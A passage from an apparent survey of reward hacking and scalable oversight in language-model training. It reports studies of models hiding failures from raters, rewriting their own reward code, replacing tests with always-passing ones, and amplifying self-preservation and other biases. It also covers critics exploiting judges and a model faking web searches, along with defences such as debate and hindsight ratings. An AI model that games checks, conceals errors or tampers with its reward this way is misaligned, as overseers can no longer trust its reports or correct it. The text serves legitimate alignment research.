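Irvine and colleagues argue that the time people spend with social chatbots is a suitable goal because these chatbots should be engaging and entertaining. But they didn't ask users whether that time was well spent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of inconsistent preferences, people may stay longer because they value the content or because they find it hard to stop. Return visits are ambiguous too, since people may come back out of enjoyment, habit or dependence.

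### What a feed promotes and what users want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about tweets the site's engagement algorithm had chosen for them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

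The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the recent tweets by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. On average, users liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more (0.06 standard deviations), and they liked its political tweets less (−0.18). But in Twitter's own tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. This suggests that attention is a poorer guide to what people want from political posts than from other posts.

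The study doesn't show how the feed affects people over months, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing content from the accounts available to each person, so the ratings don't show what users would have wanted from a much wider choice.

The researchers then rearranged each person's tweets according to what that person said they wanted to see. This selection was less angry and partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, while hostility towards the user's own side fell. Asking people what they want can therefore correct for content that merely grabs their attention, but it can also give them more of what they already believe. The researchers also tested breaking ties between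 equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side.

### When is attention a fair sign of value?

Attention is good evidence of value when people want the experience itself and can judge it as it happens. If someone asks a chatbot to run a detective game and plays happily for two hours, the game is probably fun, since a dull one would usually lose the player's attention. Checking facts later won't change whether the player had fun. The evidence is stronger if the player could easily have stopped and is glad the next day to have spent the evening that way.

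For practical questions, a long conversation can be a bad sign. Someone who asks how to reset a router wants to fix it and leave. If the conversation lasts twenty messages, the first few answers may have been wrong. A reward for continued conversation would favour those answers over one that solved the problem immediately.

Companion chatbots are harder to judge because fiction and advice can occur in the same conversation. A user may enjoy talking to a chatbot that plays a ship's doctor, then ask it about their own medication. The user can judge whether the chatbot is entertaining but may not be able to tell whether its medical advice is safe. If the reward depends only on whether the user keeps talking, an exciting but dangerous answer can score higher than one that tells them to call a pharmacist.

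## How can a rating rise because of what the rater cannot see or control?

When ChatGPT searches the web, the user can give the answer a thumbs-up without seeing the pages the model read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened, which they call *partial observability*. More time or expertise won't necessarily help these raters, because they can't see the evidence they need.

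### Hidden failure

Suppose an assistant succeeds at a task 70% of the time, and raters give 1 for an apparent success and 0.2 for a reported failure. If the assistant reports honestly, it averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Making every failure look like a success would raise its average to 1.00 without improving the work.

Hiding failures increases the rating more than a large improvement in the work does. An honest assistant that improved its success rate from 70% to 90% would average 0.92, less than the one that hides its failures. Once an assistant hides every failure, getting better at the task does not raise its rating.

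Training can amplify concealment even if the base policy rarely conceals failures. Suppose it hides 1% of them, and the learned reward matches the ratings above. By the reweighting formula from earlier, the trained policy hides 20% at β = 4 and 86% at β = 8. If a concealed failure scores 0 when raters discover it, they would have to discover more than 80% of concealed failures for honest reporting to score higher on average.

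Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one with a visible error, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. If the rater is suspicious enough, hiding errors no longer raises the rating. In small simulations, the assistant's behaviour switched at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

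To define what goes wrong, they compare the true average value of a policy's work, J, with its average value in the rater's eyes, J_obs. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overrates what happened, counting zero whenever she doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ does the same for underrating. Therefore

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

In the 70% example, concealment gives an E⁺ of 0.24 if a hidden failure is worth the same 0.2 as a reported one. A hidden failure is probably worth less, since nobody knows to fix it.

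Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error (E⁺) and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error (E⁻) but does less valuable work, because it spends too much effort on looking good. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-rated policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy isn't the best-rated, the best-rated one must show at least one of these faults. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻, the best-rated policy must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

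The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who always see the same thing when the same events occur. It also assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using the value they expect given what they can see. The theorem doesn't predict how large the errors will be. It defines deception by its effect on the rater's beliefs, so a model can deceive without intending to.

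A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would avoid the problem. In the 70% example, she would know that 30% of apparent successes were failures and rate each apparent success 0.76, so the policy would gain nothing by hiding failures. But people rate one response at a time, and training keeps changing the policy.

### Effort spent on looking good

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning what to do next. If the student fills the whole hour with details of past work, the advisor learns more about how much got done, but the research suffers.

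In another of their software examples, the assistant can install a package quietly, leaving a message only if something goes wrong, install it with a long log that the rater would rather not read, or skip the installation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that installation works 80% of the time. A quiet success is worth 1, a success with a long log 0.7, and a failed or skipped installation 0. The rater scores a silent log by how likely she thinks it is that the package is installed.

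| What the assistant does | True value | Rating if she trusts a silent log 30% | Rating if she trusts it 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Installs with a long log | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The assistant learns to write long logs if the rater is suspicious and to skip the work if the rater is trusting. Quiet installation never earns the highest rating on average, whatever the rater's level of trust, because skipping the installation leaves the same silent log without the risk of an error message.

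Even a developer who knew exactly what the rater believed might not be able to work out what she values. In the first software example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the developer can't tell from her ratings whether she would mind the suppression.

There is some evidence of similar behaviour in a released product. According to an OpenAI passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. A bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools during training, and this habit made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. The account is secondhand, and the cause it gives is a training bug rather than ratings from people who couldn't see what the browser was doing.

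Automated scorers can also miss flaws in an answer. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained against rubrics increasingly wrote that its answers met them, even when a requested derivation or explanation was missing. The language model judging the answers could still give such answers high scores.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model against an imperfect automated checker. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 responses, but more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so training had plenty of exploits to reinforce. The experiment shows how fast an existing exploit can spread, but not how often a model would find one on its own.

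The evidence that human ratings can miss hidden failures comes from experiments. Simulated users rewarded the false booking claims described earlier, and human raters approved programs with faults that the raters' own tests had missed.

### Quirks of the reward model

A reward model can favour something that raters never asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Later models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures even more.

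The company traced this to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as everywhere else. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, a reward signal meant to encourage the personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

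The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. During training, creature mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in those answers as in answers with the personality, although the reward applied only to the latter. OpenAI also used some of the model's own outputs as examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention the creatures.

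A person rating single answers could easily have missed this, because one goblin may be charming and goblins become annoying when they appear everywhere. OpenAI attributes the goblins to the personality reward rather than to users' votes, so the case is evidence of a reward quirk in a deployed product, but not of people upvoting goblins.

Quirks can also arise from correct ratings. As with length and jargon, the reward model may give credit to anything that good answers have in common. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case. They trained a small model to respond to prompts containing a certain phrase with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

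When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%.

The researchers also had people judge the original model's answers. An answer with the keyword beat one without it in 36% of comparisons, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. The answers people chose really were better, so more careful raters would have produced the same problem.

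Best-of-N sampling also amplified nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between quality and the keyword, the keyword bias no longer grew. They had created that link themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would create one to protect a bias.

Most quirks are harder to notice than goblins. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models can favour the writing style of particular language models, and that the order in which answers are presented can affect the reward models' judgements. A person reading a single answer would be unlikely to notice either bias.

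### Who rates, and when

Measured satisfaction can rise because dissatisfied users leave. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) points out that surveys of active users miss many dissatisfied users. Suppose 60 of 100 users are satisfied. If 90% of the satisfied users return the next month but only 60% of the others do, 54 satisfied and 24 dissatisfied users remain. Measured satisfaction rises from 60% to 69%, although nobody has changed their mind. After another month at the same return rates, it reaches 77%.

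When critics stop using a model, its average rating can rise, and a company can mistake this for improvement even if the model has learned nothing. The rise becomes channel exploitation if training rewards the model for driving critics away. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes how a system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. The paper proposes simple tests for whether a learning algorithm changes its audience. The tests use artificial environments, so they don't show that any released chatbot has learned to select its raters.

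The design of the feedback buttons also affects which ratings a developer receives. *Constraining Participation* (2024) combined a survey of ChatGPT users with an analysis of its interface. The interface encouraged quick, individual ratings and didn't let people revise them, so someone who found out a week later that an answer was wrong couldn't change the rating. The buttons also seemed to appeal more to frequent users and people who knew about AI.

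People's ratings of a behaviour can depend on what came before it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the researchers had scripted. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly for some people, acceptably for others and well for the rest. At the start of the last round, it did the same thing for everyone. People tended to reward this if the dog had been behaving badly and to punish it otherwise.

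The raters were judging improvement, which is a sensible way to train a dog. But a chatbot rated this way could get a higher rating for its second draft by making the first one worse. The dog followed a script, so the experiment couldn't test whether a learning system would discover this strategy.

### Changing what the rater wants

A system can also earn better ratings by changing the person who gives them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob values the first one at −100 and each later one at +100, so over three rounds the recommender earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, a system that maximises the sum of his ratings will convert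 him.

One solution is to judge everything by Bob's original preferences, which protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the system learns what he likes, it will keep showing them to him, and he may never get the chance to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A therapy chatbot could similarly encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that its user endorsed at first but would have come to question.

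Asking only the later person doesn't work either. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health makes her happier than nagging her. Eventually she eats badly and is truly satisfied, though this might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

The ratings alone can't establish that Bob and Alice were manipulated and that their later preferences therefore don't count. Suppose someone hates the idea of running, values the first run at −100, and comes to love it. The runner's ratings are the same as Bob's, but most people would probably be glad that somebody pushed the runner into it. The two cases differ in whether the influence was legitimate, which the ratings don't record. Considered value has the same weakness, as in the earlier case of the investor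 who was persuaded to put loyalty above financial security.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Each rule either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that, in many settings, it permits only inaction. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

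For chatbots, this remains mostly theoretical. Standard RLHF scores one response at a time, so a model gets little direct reward for changing what somebody will want next month. The incentive grows if the reward covers long conversations or return visits. But Carroll and colleagues warn that making the system more short-sighted can create other incentives to influence people. The persuasion experiments described earlier show that language models can change people's opinions, but the persuasion in them wasn't aimed at making users easier to please.

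### Tampering with the reward

In the previous examples, the scoring system works as built, even if somebody built it badly. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use *reward tampering* for inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. They distinguish several kinds:

- *Reward-function tampering* changes the rule that turns information into a reward, or changes the rule's output.
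- *Feedback tampering* is a form of reward-function tampering that interferes with the human feedback used to train or update the rule.
- *Input tampering* leaves the rule alone but corrupts the information it receives. An example would be a self-driving car that stops driving after finding a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived.

The main example is a small grid world where an agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. The reward starts out reversed, but visiting the user corrects it. The agent can also change the reward settings itself. An agent that maximises its reward will set the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1, then collect everything.

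Tampering differs from gaming a badly designed reward. An agent games the reward when it finds a situation that the reward function overrates and does nothing to the function or its inputs. The goblins are an example. The distinction is less clear when people provide the reward, because hiding an error message from a rater looks a lot like input tampering. Everitt and colleagues also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They count this as tampering by systems already in use, if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms are supposed to provide useful content.

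Whether something is tampering depends on what the designer meant to allow. The same change to the reward settings is a correction if a user makes it and tampering if the agent does. The rewards look the same either way, so somebody has to specify which kinds of influence are off limits.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, beginning with political sycophancy. In a small fraction of trials, the models then rewrote their own reward code, although they had never been trained to do so.

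Researchers can also make tampering much easier to study it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a model permission to change the tests that scored its code, and the model learned to replace them with tests that always passed. The paper says this set-up isn't meant to represent production systems, where a developer could withhold the permission.

A model trained on one exploit may also learn to pay more attention to the scorer in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by giving models different beliefs about an automated grader's preferences. In one test, some models learned that the grader preferred one common way of writing a loop in code, and others that it preferred another. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that models previously trained on reward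 hacking generally favoured the grader's preferences over those of other authorities more than the unmodified models did. The documents used to instil these beliefs never mentioned the earlier exploits, so the models seem to have learned a broader habit of satisfying the grader's preferences.

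## Which changes to the feedback bring ratings closer to value?

A developer who wants ratings to match value more closely can change who gives them, what help the raters get, when they rate, or how much the ratings count in training. Each change corrects a different error. An expert may catch a false claim that a novice would approve, but can be as easily swayed by flattery. Collecting ratings after the outcome is known exposes bad advice, but it won't stop a reward model from giving jargon high scores.

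### Experts and more time

The simplest way to stop raters from approving wrong answers is to hire people who know the subject and give them more time to check. The hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment misjudged roughly half of the trained models' answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) cites an accuracy of 89% on hard questions from the same dataset for annotators who could read the whole text. The comparison is rough, because those annotators were answering questions rather than judging a model's arguments, but it suggests that the time limit caused many of the errors.

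Giving raters more time is expensive, though, and skilled people still miss things. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code from ChatGPT that contained bugs. They could run the code and look things up, and they took about 50 minutes per review, but they still missed many bugs that a language model caught. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries. At that pace, reviewing one answer to each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model would take 27,500 hours.

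Searching online can also make raters more confident in wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found this in *Confirmation bias*, where people who checked long answers from GPT-4 became more confident in both the right and the wrong ones. Some participants also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this gave them no overall advantage.

In another experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. Because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, a small loss of trust in them can cancel a much larger improvement on the wrong ones. In a set of 100 answers, rejecting three more of the 75 right ones (4%) would cancel the gain from catching three more of the 25 wrong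 ones (12%).

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They concluded that these people probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't. Someone can do well by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest, without recognising a bad argument. Hiring experts helps for much the same reason, so it will help less as models learn what the experts know.

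### Critiques written by models

Some errors are hard to find but easy to confirm. A model can help by pointing them out for the rater to check.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the setting is a video game. The story ends with the words "Minecraft Steve", so a rater can confirm this in seconds. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. They also found 50% more of the intended flaws in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

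Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were also better at criticising their own work. However, they found no clear sign that a model's ability to explain flaws was catching up with its ability to recognise flawed answers. A model may therefore recognise a bad answer without telling the rater what to look for.

McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. Raters could easily have rewarded critiques that only sounded expert, which would have reproduced the original problem. The researchers therefore had contractors insert a bug into an answer and describe it before rating the critiques. Because the raters knew about at least one real fault, they were less likely to prefer an impressive critique that missed it.

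On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". Most of those tasks didn't involve code, although the researchers had trained it to review code.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Its longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more invented ones. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

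How a developer presents this help affects whether people use it well. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters an AI assistant for checking facts. It made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Raters who aren't given a verdict have to read the evidence to reach their own.

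### Does debate favour the truth?

When a single model critiques an answer, it can invent a fault and no one is there to defend the answer. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Rewarding the winner in training would give each model an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a lie when the opponent is capable.

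Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues later used. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
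|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by using best-of-N to pick the arguments that another model rated most likely to convince the judge, regardless of whether they were true. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive advisers but more accurate with more persuasive debaters. Better arguments helped both debaters, but helped the one with the right answer more. So rewarding persuasion can make judges more accurate if someone argues the other side.

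The debaters also had a tool that marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, and the judges were told to trust only verified ones. Without the tool, a debater could have made up a different plot, and a judge who hadn't read the story would have had no way to find out. Such a tool would have exposed the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It wouldn't have caught the selective quotations about the Belphins, since an opponent would have had to quote the missing lines.

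Debate probably helped in this experiment partly because it gave the judge information about the story. Debate faces a harder test when the judge can already see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI judges assess stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. One model defended its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. They compared debate with a defence that had no critic, using five pairs of models.

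Debate helped in three of the five pairs. It reduced the judges' false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often they rejected correct answers. Reducing false positives is more useful for training, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to produce more like it, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before using debate, a developer can measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and how much the judge still checks. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single critique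 may do as well as a longer exchange.

### Judges who start out wrong

People rarely judge a debate with an open mind. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed their study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim.

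Debate raised people's accuracy on two-choice questions from 41.3%, which is worse than chance, to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Even after debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time. Combining several people's judgements by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, so adding copies of the same judge can suppress the right answer.

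In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 judged claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 69% after debates and from 59.3% to 64.3% after talking to a single adviser. The 4.7-point difference in final accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested directly whether truth has an advantage, by having language models try to persuade people of true and false answers. Falsehoods were as persuasive as truths to people who were unsure, and relatively less persuasive to people already confident in the truth. But confidence was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped language models less than it helped human persuaders. An opponent may restore some of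 truth's advantage, but raters who know little about a subject can't be relied on to favor the truth on their own.

Weak judges may be more accurate if the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% compared with debate, but lowered the accuracy of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The proposed explanation is that stronger judges can learn from the conflict, while weaker ones are confused by it.

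### Training against a critic

Most of these experiments tested debates between models that weren't being trained. Training is a harder test, because the policy has thousands of attempts to find arguments that fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

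In the debate version, the model wrote a solution, then played a critic who attacked it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The judge never saw the correct answer, and the researchers used it only to measure the results:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
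| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using an AI judge instead of a checker. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak for many more training steps. With the judge alone, accuracy fell later in training while the reward kept rising, the pattern of over-optimisation described earlier. This matters a lot to developers without an answer key, because they can't see when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

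However, the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers prevented this by capping critiques at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such limits. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to make spurious objections.

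A word limit may also stop the critic from explaining a complicated mistake. The judge was an AI and the problems all had checkable answers, so this experiment doesn't show that debate would keep a model honest when people judge its advice. It does show that an opponent can slow reward hacking during training, which we can't learn from finished debates.

### Rating after the outcome

Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice can make that prediction too optimistic. *RLHS* addresses this by collecting the rating after the rater has seen a simulated outcome.

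In its main setting, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask. A larger language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, simulates whether the product meets the customer's needs, and then gives feedback. Buying nothing has a true utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. Paying £500 when the cheapest suitable television costs £400 has a utility of 0.8.

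The researchers then tested two of the trained models on 200 people, who rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
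| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that compared these models by thumbs-ups at the end of each chat would see no reason to prefer either. The hindsight model also did better on some tests unrelated to shopping. It averaged 50% on tests for made-up content, compared with 44% before training and 43% after training on immediate feedback. Its sycophancy rate was slightly lower, at 66.7%, compared with 68.5% before training and 70.0% after training on immediate feedback.

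Hindsight simulation can remove the reward for exaggeration even when the simulator is somewhat inaccurate. Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution, but the simulator estimates a 30% chance that it has it. If a false claim persuades the customer to buy, the expected utility in the simulation is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4, so admitting that the feature is missing still scores higher. The chatbot can't raise the 30% by sounding more confident, because the estimate doesn't depend on what the chatbot says. But if the estimate were 60%, the false claim would score 0.2 and training would reward it.

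Real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes, but they can take a long time. The restaurant investor would need a year to find out how good the advice she received was, and by then the company might have replaced the model. She might also have forgotten the conversation, or followed advice from several people. Simulation avoids the delay, and nobody has to suffer real losses to produce training data. But the researchers acknowledge that one simple simulation may not be enough when the consequences unfold over many stages.

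People also rarely see the outcome of what they didn't do. In the human study, participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so they would have had no reason to mark down a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase. A company that relied on hindsight ratings might therefore train an overcautious model that discourages people from doing anything that could visibly go wrong.

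### Should people rate answers to their own questions?

Lambert raises the open question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than those trained on other people's ratings.

A rater might prefer a reply that agrees with the user because agreeing seems kinder or more supportive, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater might share the belief and think the reply is correct. Having someone other than the user rate the reply helps mainly in the second case, because a person who writes a mistaken prompt usually believes the mistake, while a stranger may not.

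Suppose people who hold a misconception choose the reply that agrees with it 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. Authors who all hold the misconception would choose agreement 70% of the time. If 30% of the population shares it, strangers would choose agreement only 49% of the time. But if 80% shares it, strangers would choose agreement 64% of the time, so replacing authors with strangers as raters would achieve little. Independent rating should therefore help less when a misconception is more common.

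To test the conjecture, researchers could show the same prompts and replies, with the same instructions, to the people who wrote the prompts and to randomly chosen strangers. Beforehand, the researchers would ask the strangers what they believed about each subject. If only strangers who shared the prompt writer's mistake favoured replies that agreed with it, shared belief would be the cause. If better-informed strangers favoured those replies too, they would be rewarding support for the user. The researchers would then train a reward model and a policy on each group's ratings, because training might widen or narrow any difference between them.

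Shapira and colleagues didn't run such an experiment. McAleese and colleagues noticed that contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than other people did. This supports the conjecture only weakly, because the contractors were rating their own work rather than answers to their own questions.

Another drawback of using strangers as raters is that they don't know what the prompt's author needed. A developer could ask the author whether the reply addressed their problem and ask someone else whether it was true.

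### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If raters favour agreement and better ratings are too expensive, the developer can correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues propose doing this for prompts in which the user holds a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y) \qquad\qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

A(y) is 1 if the reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average training weights of agreeing and correcting replies. Subtracting λ multiplies the weight of every agreeing reply by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. With this value of λ, the average weight of agreeing replies falls from m₁ to m₀, so training no longer makes agreement more common. If agreeing replies already have the lower average weight, λ is zero.

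In the earlier example at β = 2, the ratio m₁/m₀ is 2.72, so λ is 0.5, which cancels the agreeing replies' advantage. Agreement stays at 40% after training instead of rising to 64%.

The penalty is the same for all agreeing replies, so it doesn't affect how training chooses among them, or among corrections. Training can still favor a clear correction over a muddled one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so if the base policy agrees with 40% of mistakes, the corrected policy will too.

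Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. A simpler version uses one λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs, so that agreement doesn't rise on average, though it may still rise on some prompts. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

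The main difficulty is recognising agreement. A reply can support a false belief through what it leaves out, without ever saying "you're right". Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing replies because their agreement is subtle. In the same example, with λ still at 0.5, the results would be:

| β | Agreement without a penalty | With a perfect detector | With a detector that misses one in five |
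|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 40% | 47% |
| 4 | 83% | 40% | 60% |
| 8 | 97% | 40% | 89% |

At β = 8, more than 90% of agreeing replies would be the subtle kind. A developer who measured sycophancy with the same detector would count only 6% of all replies as agreeing and might conclude that the penalty had worked very well. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations, their model learned to discourage travel instead.

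To apply the penalty, the developer also needs to know that the user's belief is false. Applying it to every prompt would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right.

Length is much easier to correct because software can count words exactly. A developer can subtract a penalty for length, remove the direction that represents length from the reward model's activations, or adjust for length statistically, as Arena does with its public votes. But a word count doesn't show whether the extra words were useful, and some developers have overcorrected.

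### Replacing the rater

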